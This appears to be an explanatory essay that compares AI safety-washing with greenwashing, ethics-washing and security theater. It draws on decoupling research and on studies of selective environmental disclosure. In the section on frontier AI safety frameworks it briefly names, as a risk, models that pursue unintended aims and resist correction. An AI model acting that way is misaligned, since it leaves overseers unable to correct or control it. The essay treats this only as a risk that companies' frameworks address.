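# Greenwashing, ethics-washing and security theater as precedents for AI safety-washing

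## What greenwashing, ethics-washing, security theater and safety-washing mean

Greenwashing means misleading people about a firm's environmental performance or a product's environmental benefits. Ethics-washing and safety-washing are newer terms modeled on it. Ethics-washing means displaying a commitment to ethics, through principles, boards or funded research, without matching it in practice. Critics have applied the term mostly to technology companies and their AI ethics boards. Safety-washing means making an AI company or its work look safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. The security technologist Bruce Schneier separately coined "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer while adding little or no security, whether or not anyone means to deceive. All four can be called "cosmetic responsibility", meaning measures that look responsible but change appearances more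 than conduct or outcomes.

People compare AI safety-washing with these earlier cases because companies building the most capable AI make safety promises that outsiders struggle to check. Oil firms, cigarette makers and airport authorities made similar promises decades earlier, and there is now a good deal of evidence about what came of them. Whether any of that evidence applies to AI depends partly on what terms like "greenwashing" and "safety-washing" mean, and people use them loosely.

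### Intention and usefulness

An accusation of greenwashing often implies both that somebody meant to deceive and that the measure does nothing, but neither has to be true for the word to apply.

Definitions of greenwashing differ on whether it must be intentional. Merriam-Webster defines the noun *greenwash* as something intended to make a product or policy appear greener than it is, but its definition of the verb does not mention intent. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) compares scholarly definitions and finds that most assume someone in the firm decides to greenwash. Bowen thinks this is too narrow, because a firm's actions can also fail to match its words when a programme disappoints or internal politics diverts the money. Organization scholars call a lasting gap between words and actions decoupling. Bowen gives the example of the bank HSBC, which committed itself to carbon neutrality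 in 2005 and gave it up in 2011, explaining that the market for carbon offsets had not developed as expected. The example is slightly odd, since HSBC announced the retreat itself, but it illustrates how a gap can open without anyone planning it.

Leaving intention out of the definition is also practical, because an outsider can often show that a claim was misleading but seldom what an executive intended when approving it.

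The narrowest definition in Bowen's survey comes from the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, who in 2011 equated greenwashing with selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes favorable facts and withholds unfavorable ones, so that its true statements create a false overall picture. The definition is precise enough for economists to build models on, but Bowen argues that it covers only what firms disclose and misses what they build or organize for show, such as a green reception area at Walmart.

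A measure can do some good and still mislead people about the company behind it. Bowen suggests that even purely symbolic gestures may benefit society in the long run, because labels and programmes spread ideas that firms later take more seriously. This conjecture about slow change would be hard to test on any single firm.

To call a measure security theater is to judge what it achieves, whereas the three "washing" terms concern a mismatch between how an organization looks and how it is. A checkpoint is theater if it would not stop an attacker, regardless of whether its officers believe in the routine or the politician who ordered it was cynical.

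| Term | What has gone wrong | Must someone intend to mislead? | Must the measure be useless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwashing | A firm or product looks greener than it is | No, though many definitions assume it | No |
| Ethics-washing | A display of ethical commitment has no matching commitment behind it | No, though the accusation usually implies it | No; a board may still give good advice |
| Security theater | People feel safer and are hardly any safer | No | Very nearly |
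| Safety-washing | An AI company or its work looks safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is | No | No |

### Where "greenwashing" comes from

Most scholars credit the word "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay by the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the environmental group NRDC, Westerveld was a student visiting a hotel in Fiji when he noticed that it asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which would also save the hotel money. But Merriam-Webster dates the noun to 1987 and the verb to 1989, and its editors note that no online reference states where Westerveld's essay appeared, if it appeared at all.

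One forum post on AI puts the term's origin in the 1960s, which seems to confuse the word with the practice. Companies did advertise their greenness then. CorpWatch's *A Brief History of Greenwash*, an excerpt from a 1997 book by Joshua Karliner, reports that American public utilities spent more than $300 million on advertising in 1969, over eight times what they spent on the anti-pollution research that the advertisements praised. But critics at the time, such as the former advertising executive Jerry Mander, called this "ecopornography". The practice seems to go back at least to the 1960s and the word to the mid-1980s. Westerveld probably coined the word, though this is undocumented.

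### The towel card and the butterfly preserve

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, brought the comparison with greenwashing to many people who work on AI safety. It also discusses hotel towel cards. The post says the cards probably do a little good on balance and accepts that some of the people who put them up earnestly care, but it suggests that hotels might care less about wasting water if utilities cost less.

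The card becomes greenwashing when guests read it as a sign that the hotel treats the environment well in general, and the hotel actually treats it badly. As the story is usually told, this was Westerveld's complaint. Hotels with such cards made little effort to cut waste where doing so would have cost them money. Wanting to save money does not by itself make the card greenwashing. If a hotel wrote, "Please reuse your towels. It saves water, and it saves us money," the laundry would shrink by about as much and nobody would be misled.

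Chevron's butterfly preserve, the other example in the post, is harder to judge. One of the few surviving colonies of the El Segundo blue, an endangered butterfly, lives on a two-acre site inside Chevron's refinery in Los Angeles County. According to *Safetywashing*, Chevron spends little on maintaining the site and many millions on television advertisements about it. This is weak evidence about Chevron's spending, because the author took the comparison from Karliner's book, which is critical of Chevron, and warned in a footnote that it might be misleading.

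The evidence on the butterflies themselves is firmer. According to Chevron's fact sheet *el segundo blue butterfly*, an amateur collector found the species on refinery grounds in 1975, a year before the federal government listed it as endangered. The company put up a fence, brought in an entomologist, and has transplanted more than 15,000 buckwheat plants since 1983. Chevron has an interest in presenting its own work favorably, but the population counts come from another source. The Center for Biological Diversity, in *El Segundo blue*, gives estimates of about 2,000 butterflies on the site between 1965 and 1976, 400 in 1986, and 5,000 to 7,000 in 1996, and attributes the recovery to intensive management. The low point came a year after Chevron launched "People Do", its long-running series of nature advertisements. If the company was already boasting about the butterfly then, it did so before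 the population had recovered enough to support the claim.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Recovery Plan for the El Segundo Blue Butterfly* (1998) measures the preserve at 1.6 acres, out of dunes that once covered about 3,200, and records that building the refinery in 1911 split those dunes in two. The agency considered the colony at risk because the site was so small and had so few kinds of native plants. None of the butterfly's four known locations, including Chevron's, had permanent protection. E Magazine's *Perception is Reality* (1990s) reported that laws such as the Endangered Species Act required Chevron to carry out most of the habitat projects in its "People Do" advertisements before it could destroy other habitat by drilling. Meanwhile, the company's trade association was lobbying Congress to weaken those laws. The magazine did not specify which projects were required, so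 it is unclear whether the butterfly preserve was one of them.

The campaign seems to have worked. Bowen writes that in the late 1980s Chevron recorded a better environmental reputation than other oil companies among consumers in the areas where the advertisements ran.

A viewer could therefore believe every statement about the butterfly and still end up with a false idea of Chevron. If the preserve is a case of greenwashing, it is because viewers could draw an unsound conclusion about an oil company's conduct from two acres of buckwheat, even though the conservation was real. It is hard to say whether anyone meant them to draw that conclusion. David Soblin, who created the advertisements, told E Magazine that people most wanted oil companies to be environmentally responsible, but a marketer would say that whether or not he thought Chevron deserved the credit.

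### Why the public has to take claims on trust

Hardly any of those viewers could have visited the refinery's butterfly habitat. It is on private land closed to the public, as Caro, Fu and colleagues observed in *A Pathway to Recovery for the El Segundo Blue Butterfly (Euphilotes allyni)* (2025). Even if they had visited, they would have learned only about the butterflies and not about the rest of Chevron's business.

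Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of an exchange knows much more than the other about what is on offer. Buyers often find out what they need to know by inspecting or using the product. Someone can sit in a chair before buying it, and someone who buys a used car will know within a few months whether it was a bad one. But some qualities stay hidden even after purchase. A driver can use "cleaner" gasoline for twenty years and learn nothing about how its refiner treats rivers. The driver can't tell an honest claim from an empty one, and the empty one is usually cheaper to make.

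Outside experts can narrow the gap if they get access, as entomologists did at El Segundo, where they counted butterflies year after year. It is less clear what experts could count to measure a company's overall commitment to the environment or to safety.

AI has the same problem. A person who uses a chatbot can tell whether its answers are helpful, but not whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities before release, how honestly the developer interpreted the results, or whether bad results would have stopped the launch. Years of trouble-free use are weak evidence of safety, because the worst harms in question are rare or have not happened yet.

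### The word reaches AI

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These three have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The dangers are mostly severe. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. It might also automate AI research so quickly that people lose oversight of it, or pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. The companies promise responses that include stronger security and, in some cases, holding a model back.

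*Safetywashing* was about AI alignment, not these frameworks. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The post warned that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. Its example, and so the first target of the accusation, was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every piece of software with a programming interface, and that described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The author thought the project probably did more harm than good to safety, but had talked to nobody there and knew the plans only from the company's website. The author offered the word mainly in the belief that people notice a thing more easily once it has a name.

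The post may not have been the first to use "safety-washing". A commenter recalled hearing the term often while working in AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter. The author replied that a search before publication had turned up little. It is more accurate to credit the post with spreading the term than with inventing it.

Lizka Vaintrob extended the idea in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The concern in the 2022 post was that a research field would fill up with mislabelled projects, while Vaintrob wrote more about companies and the public. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or talk about "safety" when it means inoffensive chatbots. It might set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob thought some of this could be better than nothing, but she worried about the side effects. People might work for or fund a harmful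 project without realizing it was harmful, and a company that already gets credit for being safe has less reason to become safe. She said she was not an expert and guessed that fighting safety-washing was not the best use of most people's time.

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a business uses. It is different from AI safety-washing, and a firm can do either without the other, but Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became...*, likens it to greenwashing too.

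Both forum authors borrowed the comparison with greenwashing, and neither tested it. The shared suffix is not evidence that an AI company will behave like an oil company. The older cases are a guide to how frontier AI companies will behave only if the conditions that made it worthwhile for companies in those industries to merely look responsible also exist in AI, and if the differences between the industries are too small to matter.

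## When stated policy and actual practice come apart

In the 1970s, sociologists explained why organizations' actions so often fail to match their words, drawing partly on studies of schools. Research on this mismatch, known as decoupling, still starts from their explanation.

### Why organizations adopt structures they hardly use

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations have formal structures if those structures don't control the work. By formal structure they meant an organization's blueprint: its departments, job titles, programmes and written policies, and the goals that connect them. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding rules that people broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual theory that organizations build such structures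 to coordinate complicated work efficiently.

Meyer and Rowan argue that much of an organization's formal structure comes from outside it. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organization is expected to have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work, though the beliefs may still be true.

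Outsiders accept an organization that adopts the approved structures as acting properly. This legitimacy makes it easier to get loans and donations, and it gives some protection when things go wrong. A manager whose plan has failed can point to the economic analysis behind it, even if nobody read or believed the analysis. An organization without the approved structures risks lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. According to Meyer and Rowan, a business needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

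These structures often get in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organization that refused to adopt the structures would lose the support they bring. If it admitted that they do not suit its work, or promised to reform them, it would cast doubt on its current arrangements. The more stable solution is to keep the structures and loosen their connection to daily work.

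Managers hand the work to professionals and do not look closely at it. They define success as doing the activity, so a hospital succeeds by treating patients, whether or not it cures them. They avoid collecting data on results. They also minimize inspection or make it ceremonial, because it would record the gap between policy and practice. Instead, they rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence", the assumption that everyone is doing their job in good faith. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this keeps their relationship with the organization steadier than checking would.

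Meyer and Rowan did not regard any of this as fraud. People who publicly commit themselves to an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and the two sociologists took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. They expected decoupling to be more common where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show in court that a high school graduate is defective. Organizations sometimes make their output harder to inspect by redefining what they produce.

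### Incentive plans and buybacks that stayed on paper

Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations, not measurements. Their propositions are hard to test across many organizations because researchers must observe both the policy and the practice in each one. Corporate finance proved well suited to such tests because American companies publish a lot about both.

In the 1980s, large investors pressed companies to show that executives worked in shareholders' interests. Many firms adopted long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash if the firm meets performance goals over several years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans because they made their pay less certain. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) found that firms with powerful chief executives or poor past performance were especially likely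 to adopt a plan and then not use it. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later adopters seemed more interested in the legitimacy they gained by having one.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined whether investors reacted differently to plans that firms did not use. The 408 large and medium-sized companies they studied adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991, but never made an award under 102 of them. Every company that used its plan made the first awards at adoption, so the unused plans were not just slow to start.

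Share prices rose about equally whether or not firms used their plans. Over the two days up to the announcement, shares of firms that used their plans gained 1.85 percent more than shares of similar risk, compared with 2.13 percent more for firms that did not. Both groups still had a gain of between 1.5 and 2 percent about a year later. The explanation a firm gave made more difference than whether it used the plan. Among firms that did not use their plans, the two-day gain was 2.83 percent when the firm presented the plan as aligning executives' interests with shareholders', and 1.37 percent when it did not.

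Investors could have discovered that the plans were unused, as Westphal and Zajac did, by reading proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. The reaction may have stayed favorable partly because investors try to guess how other investors will respond, so a skeptic who expects everyone else to be pleased still has a reason to buy.

Investors' reactions also change as ideas of good corporate conduct change. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes further research by the same pair on share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own shares. Investors' reactions to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, at about the time beliefs about good corporate practice shifted.

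Companies can easily announce stock buybacks and then neglect them, because the board approves a number of shares but sets no date. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, a firm bought only 9 percent of the shares available under a plan in each year the plan was open.

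Firms bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive took office. They also bought back less when they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own buybacks, and when they had previously left an incentive plan unused. Executives seem to learn, from other firms and from their own experience, that they can get away with not carrying out such a policy. Pension funds and other large investors had pushed for policies like these, but firms in which they held more stock bought back, if anything, less.

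The buyback results need some caution, partly because the estimated effect of a chief executive's power was small. An increase of about one standard deviation in the index of power was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the share of the plan that a firm carried out each year. A firm may also announce a buyback sincerely and then have to spend the money on a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac accept this, but think such events are unlikely to explain why firms with powerful chief executives bought less. The incentive plans are stronger evidence, because a firm that never makes an award has not carried out any of its plan.

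### A committee that never meets and a committee that changes nothing

An unused incentive plan is an example of a policy-practice gap, in which an organization does not carry out its stated policy. Critics have said much the same about some companies' membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme. In 2012 the organization scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on this gap and overlooked the means-ends gap, in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy does not serve its stated purpose. They argued that this second form of decoupling was becoming more common and more consequential.

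Suppose a company announces that a safety committee will review every new product before it goes on sale. If the committee never meets, there is a policy-practice gap, and anyone who can see the committee's calendar can prove it. Now suppose the committee meets every month, reads the reports and signs the forms, but the products are no safer than they would have been without it. The company has done what it promised, but there is a means-ends gap.

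The means-ends gap is much harder to prove, since the minutes would show that the committee was working hard. If it had never rejected a product, its approval might be a formality, but engineers might also be fixing problems beforehand because they know the committee will review their work. To tell which, an outsider would need some idea of what the products would have been like without the committee, perhaps from accident rates before and after the company set it up.

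Bromley and Powell linked the rise of means-ends gaps to growing demands for accountability and transparency. Outside scrutiny puts pressure on an organization to follow its stated policies. But checking that a committee met is easier than checking that it prevented an accident, so an organization can satisfy its auditors while achieving little.

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes an unnamed development charity working in Southeast Asia. Its British head office began counting how many people its projects reached, because donors wanted evidence that it was managing their money well. The Asian office had been good at devising small projects suited to local conditions, but it now repeated existing projects to raise the count. It avoided advocacy work, whose beneficiaries are hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly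 any evidence that people's health improved. "In the books it's a success story," the director for Asian operations told the researchers. "But for us it's a failure."

### Whether empty talk stays empty

A policy adopted for show may later be put into practice. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the sociologist András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a new budgeting system on paper, but officials went on allocating money much as before. To make the system look credible, the agency hired people trained to run it. These recruits believed in the system, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest.

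Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made a more general case in 2013 for what they called "aspirational talk", in which a company describes ideals it does not yet live up to. They argued that such talk can be a step toward action, because it raises expectations and gives employees and critics something to hold the company to. If companies could talk only about what they had already achieved, they might set lower goals. The argument is theoretical and leaves open how often such talk leads to action.

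But talk can also remove the pressure to act, and Westphal and Zajac (1998) found evidence of this. Besides incentive plans, investors wanted firms to appoint more directors from outside the company and to stop letting the chief executive also chair the board. Firms that had adopted an incentive plan in the previous three years were less likely to make either change, even if they had never used the plan. The results imply that, compared with firms that had no plan, those with an unused plan had less than half the odds of splitting the two jobs. Firms that used their plans were also less likely to split the jobs, but their shareholders had at least received one of the reforms they wanted.

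This finding does not prove that the unused plans prevented reform. A chief executive strong enough to leave a plan unused may also be strong enough to remain chair. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how much control the board had beforehand, which reduces this doubt but does not remove it.

The two sides may be describing different kinds of empty policy. The agency that Tilcsik studied had to hire people to keep up appearances, and those people had convictions of their own. Adopting an incentive plan brings nobody new into a company, and the chief executive had a personal reason to prevent its use and was often in a good position to do so. This suggests that an empty policy is more likely to become real if it gives someone inside the organization both a reason to insist on it and enough influence to be heard. If so, a safety committee with its own staff would have better prospects than a written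 pledge. Waiting for a company to act on its policy seems less promising, since firms that had left incentive plans unused later carried out less of their buybacks.

### When policymakers do not mean it either

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers sometimes promote a practice for the sake of appearances and silently expect organizations to adopt it only for show. They call this "symbolic pressure". Most research on decoupling assumes instead that the people who demand a policy want organizations to carry it out.

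Their evidence comes from the same charity. The British director who had introduced the count of beneficiaries told them it was meant only to give the organization and its supporters a sense of the scale of its work. He knew the figure could not capture what the projects achieved, and he was frustrated that some staff treated it as the most important thing. The researchers think he had expected the Asian office to report its numbers and otherwise carry on as before, but the staff took the instruction literally. More decoupling would have been better here for the people the charity served. Ramoglou and colleagues do not extend this defense to ethical commitments such as protecting the environment, which they think organizations should take seriously.

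One charity is weak evidence for a claim about policymakers in general. The director was a manager instructing his own staff, not a legislator or a regulator. He was also explaining himself after the count had caused trouble, when he had a reason to play down its importance. Still, governments probably sometimes do the same. Meyer and Rowan observed in 1977 that American federal authorities liked to evaluate social programmes run by states and private bodies but usually did not evaluate the ones they fully controlled.

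The wording of a demand seldom reveals whether the policymaker means it. An official who tells organizations that they must do well on some measure may believe in the measure, not care about it, or doubt that it works. An official who doubts it may enforce it anyway or hope that organizations will quietly ignore it. Ramoglou and colleagues think that sanctions, which are penalties such as fines or lost funding for failing to do what was promised, are a more reliable sign. If an official has clearly tied a sanction to the demand, or has already punished an organization for ignoring it, the pressure is probably real.

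## Why firms greenwash

In the 2000s, American companies had little reason to fear punishment for greenwashing. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, brought 37 cases over environmental claims in the 1990s and then none until 2009, when it brought five. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) attributes greenwashing mainly to such weak and unpredictable regulation. But firms under the same rules behave differently, so the paper also looks for causes in markets, inside companies and in how managers think.

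### From weak rules to wishful thinking

Delmas and Burbano sort firms by how well they perform on the environment and whether they talk about it.

| | Bad environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks about it favorably** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **Says nothing** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A silent polluter becomes a greenwasher when it starts to advertise itself as green, and a vocal green firm becomes one when its environmental performance declines. Delmas and Burbano focus on advertising because a firm can change that faster than it can change its factories. Their table of firm types doesn't include firms with mixed environmental records.

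Consumers and investors favor firms that look green, and firms also watch their rivals. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that its competitors had made public commitments before it did. Campaigners and journalists discourage greenwashing by exposing misleading claims, but the only penalty they can impose is damage to a firm's reputation.

How a company pays its managers probably matters too. A manager who has to meet a quota of favorable publicity has a reason not to check carefully whether a claim is true. A large, old company may take years to do what its chief executive has announced. A marketing department may exaggerate simply because nobody in product development corrected it.

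Delmas and Burbano also blame ordinary habits of mind. A manager may announce a green target today, intend to pay for it next year, and then put off the expense again. Optimism adds to the problem. In a survey they cite, a third of new entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 100 percent, though the group gave businesses like theirs an average chance of only 59 percent. A manager with the same outlook might overrate the rewards of a green claim and underrate the risk of getting caught.

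Delmas and Burbano did not test this framework by measuring which firms greenwash, and they took much of their evidence on pay and psychology from research on other subjects, such as household saving and defense fraud. Green advertising nearly tripled after 2006 while the Federal Trade Commission did very little, which fits their emphasis on regulation. But demand for green products was also growing, and advertising might have grown as fast under a stricter agency.

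### What a firm gains by telling half the story

Activists often treat open polluters more gently than hypocritical ones. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award because its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign featured renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Exxon, which had been publicly skeptical about climate change for years, attracted less attention. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how firms behave when activists punish such hypocrisy.

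The model covers just selective disclosure. One of its examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

The model runs in this order:

1. A firm has two activities, and each turns out either well or badly for the environment. Everyone knows the odds of success, which amount to the firm's reputation.
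2. The manager may or may not learn how each activity turned out. Investors cannot tell how much the manager knows.
3. The manager decides what to publish, with the aim of raising the share price. Withholding a result is possible but lying is not, because outsiders can verify anything the firm publishes.
4. Investors value the firm on what it has published, allowing for the chance that it is hiding something.
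5. If the firm has published one success and nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates. The activist may find proof that the manager hid a failure, and then runs a campaign that costs the firm money.
6. Eventually all the results become public.

The activist punishes the firm for hiding a failure, not for the failure itself. The activist can't wait until the end to do this, because by then everyone can see the failure but nobody can tell whether the manager knew about it earlier.

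A manager with only good news publishes all of it, and a manager with only bad news publishes nothing. A manager who knows of one success and one failure has a harder choice. Publishing both is honest, publishing only the success is greenwashing, and publishing nothing is safe from the activist.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose a success is worth $10 million to the firm, a failure is worth nothing, and managers learn each result half the time. Investors think each of a trusted firm's activities has an 80 percent chance of success, and each of a distrusted firm's has a 40 percent chance. Each firm has had one success and one failure, and its managers know both results. A firm that publishes only its success has a 20 percent chance of being caught and punished. Lyon and Maxwell's equations give the following expected values, with each firm's best choice in bold.

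| Illustration: value of the firm in $ millions | Trusted firm, $10m penalty | Distrusted firm, $10m penalty | Trusted firm, $50m penalty | Distrusted firm, $50m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes both results | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Publishes only the success | **14.7** | **10.5** | 8 | 4 |
| Publishes nothing | 13.3 | 5 | **12.7** | 5 |

Both firms greenwash under the smaller penalty. The trusted firm gets $10 million for its success and another $6.7 million because investors guess the other activity probably went well too. It then loses $2 million on average to the activist, or 20 percent of the penalty.

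The larger penalty costs $10 million on average, enough to stop both firms from greenwashing. The distrusted firm publishes everything, because investors expected little of it, so its success is welcome news and admitting the failure costs it little. The trusted firm publishes nothing, because investors already assume it does well and admitting the failure would cost it more than the success would bring in.

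Reputation matters even with the smaller penalty. With these numbers, a firm whose chance of success was below 20 percent would publish both results, one above about 95 percent would publish nothing, and those in between would greenwash. This may explain why some studies have found that cleaner firms disclose more and others that they disclose less. Cleaner firms have more good news to publish, but they are also more likely to keep quiet when the news is mixed.

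Lyon and Maxwell suggest that silence becomes less attractive when investors know that a firm tracks its environmental results carefully, because they then take silence as a sign of bad news. The more likely the manager is to know the results, the closer the firm comes to full disclosure. Firms in the model have no reason to adopt such tracking themselves, because they would lose the excuse of ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policy to encourage it.

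The model simplifies by assuming that the activist follows a fixed rule, that the firm cannot lie, and that the firm's pollution does not depend on what it publishes. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. This is roughly how the model predicts firms with poor reputations will respond to scrutiny, though the added space does not necessarily mean the reports were more candid.

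### Selective disclosure in 45 countries

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a 2014 draft by Marquis and Toffel, is a much larger study. It uses data from the research firm Trucost to examine which of 4,750 listed companies, headquartered in 45 countries, published their harmless figures and withheld the damaging ones between 2004 and 2007. The draft became a 2016 article with Zhou as a third author.

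Trucost lists the kinds of pollution and resource use that a company's industries involve, and records which of them the company reports. Marquis and Toffel score selective disclosure as the share of items reported minus the share of environmental damage those items account for. In their example, a railroad reports 22 of 27 items (81 percent), but these account for only 51 percent of the damage, so its score is 0.30. A company that reports mainly its most damaging items gets a negative score. The average score was −0.10, so by this measure the typical company was not hiding its worst figures.

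More damaging companies were less selective. Companies one standard deviation higher in damage scored about 0.10 lower for selectivity, a little under half a standard deviation. Companies from countries with closer ties to the rest of the world also scored about 0.10 lower, but this result was not statistically significant under another method of analysis. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange scored only 0.03 lower.

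On average, companies were no less selective in countries with more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties, though Marquis and Toffel had expected them to be. But both factors strengthened the tendency of more damaging companies to be more candid, by roughly 16 and 12 percent respectively for each standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel conclude that these companies disclose more because more people are watching them, which agrees with Lyon and Maxwell's prediction about firms with poor reputations.

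Another possible explanation starts with how Trucost estimated damage, which was largely from a company's revenue in each industry. A company could therefore count as "damaging" because it was in a dirty industry, not necessarily because it was run worse than its competitors. In steel and cement, greenhouse gases do most of the damage, and a company that reports only those gets a good score. If greenhouse gases are also what companies report most readily, companies in these industries would look candid even without outside scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel also acknowledge that they could not observe motives and that some selective disclosure may be accidental.

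### Utilities that exaggerated and utilities that were too modest

Researchers could compare what American electric utilities claimed with what they emitted. In the 1990s the Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry in which companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases. Its loose rules let a utility report on a single successful project and leave out the rest of its business. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, found that participating utilities as a group reported cuts while their emissions rose, and that emissions fell at the utilities that stayed out.

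Many participating utilities exaggerated their emissions cuts, but many others claimed smaller cuts than they had made, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwashing". Their 2014 paper, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, covers 54 participants from 1995 to 2003, with 396 yearly observations. They calculated each utility's actual emissions from its fuel records, which a company officer had to certify as true. Many reports were close to accurate, and the median report overstated the cut by 5.5 percent.

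Growing utilities tended to exaggerate. Kim and Lyon think this is because a growing utility needs permits for new plants and wants regulators to think well of it. These utilities seemed to exaggerate less under scrutiny. A 1 percent increase in growth was associated with 63 percent more exaggeration in a hypothetical state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, and 23 percent more in a state with average membership.

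Utilities were more likely to understate their emissions cuts after their state deregulated the electricity market, particularly when profits were low. Before deregulation, public authorities set the return a utility could earn on its investments. Afterwards, investors had more reason to worry about costs, and they often dislike voluntary environmental spending. Studies that Kim and Lyon cite found that share prices fell by about 1 percent when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts, so a utility with worried investors had a reason to understate its own. "Companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely," Lyon said in *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of the research.

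Kim and Lyon followed the same utilities over several years, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain their results. Deregulation, which affected 22 of the 54 utilities, also comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because states, not the utilities, decided on it.

Their finding about growth is less secure. A growing utility burns more fuel, so if it keeps reporting the same few successful projects, the gap between its claims and its actual emissions will widen each year, whatever its motives. A shrinking utility's emissions fall even if it has no projects to report, so it appears to understate its reductions. Kim and Lyon adjusted for changes in total emissions and found no significant difference between utilities that reported on projects and those that reported on the whole company. This weakens the case that changes in size, rather than motives, explain the pattern,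 but probably does not rule it out.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. In one estimate, a $1 billion fall in profit was associated with 16 percent more understatement in a deregulated market. In another, which accounted for the influence of environmental groups, the increase was 133 percent in a state with average Sierra Club membership.

### Directors, investors and whether greenwashing pays

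*The agency of greenwashing* (Gianfrate, Ghitti and Palma, 2024) found that firms with more independent directors tended to greenwash more, even though these directors, who have no other ties to the company, are supposed to keep managers honest.

This does not prove that independent directors cause greenwashing. A company under criticism might appoint independent directors and publish green claims, both to look respectable. Formally independent directors may also owe their seats to the chief executive, a problem also discussed in Westphal and Zajac's study of share buybacks.

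Recent work also questions whether poor performers simply publish good news and hide bad news. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, studied firms on the two main American stock exchanges and found support for the idea that what a poor performer discloses depends instead on financial materiality, roughly whether the information would matter to investors.

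It is not clear that greenwashing pays. According to *Does Greenwashing Hurt Firm Value?* (2025), some studies find that firms that greenwash are worth less, while others find that they are worth more or find no relationship. If shareholders gain nothing on average, causes inside the firm become more plausible. For example, a manager can earn a bonus from a flattering claim even if the company doesn't benefit.

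### Greenhushing

Greenhushing is deliberate silence about real environmental achievements. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms keep quiet because they fear activists, while the utilities Kim and Lyon studied seem to have played down their emissions cuts because they feared investors. In 2005 interviews that Lyon and Maxwell cite, many managers said they sought little or no publicity for their good deeds, and many worried that it would look self-serving.

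The utility registry offers indirect evidence that fear of critics causes greenhushing. Utilities were less likely to join it if their headquarters were in a state with more Sierra Club members, and those that stayed out cut their emissions. But a utility might also have stayed out because it thought the registry was a waste of time, or might have publicized its cuts elsewhere. Among the utilities that joined, environmental scrutiny was associated with less understatement as well as less exaggeration, although the evidence on understatement was weaker.

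Silence is also hard to measure. In Marquis and Toffel's study, companies that published nothing and companies that published everything both scored zero.

The claim that stricter rules have increased greenhushing still rests largely on prediction. Delmas and Burbano warned in 2011 that tougher regulation might lead firms to drop helpful green claims along with misleading ones, and Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts the same for trusted firms. But the utility data end in 2003 and the 45-country data in 2007, and neither study compared firms before and after a stricter law on green claims. Predictions in this field deserve some caution, since Lyon himself had expected greenwashing to decline and was surprised when it grew, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*.

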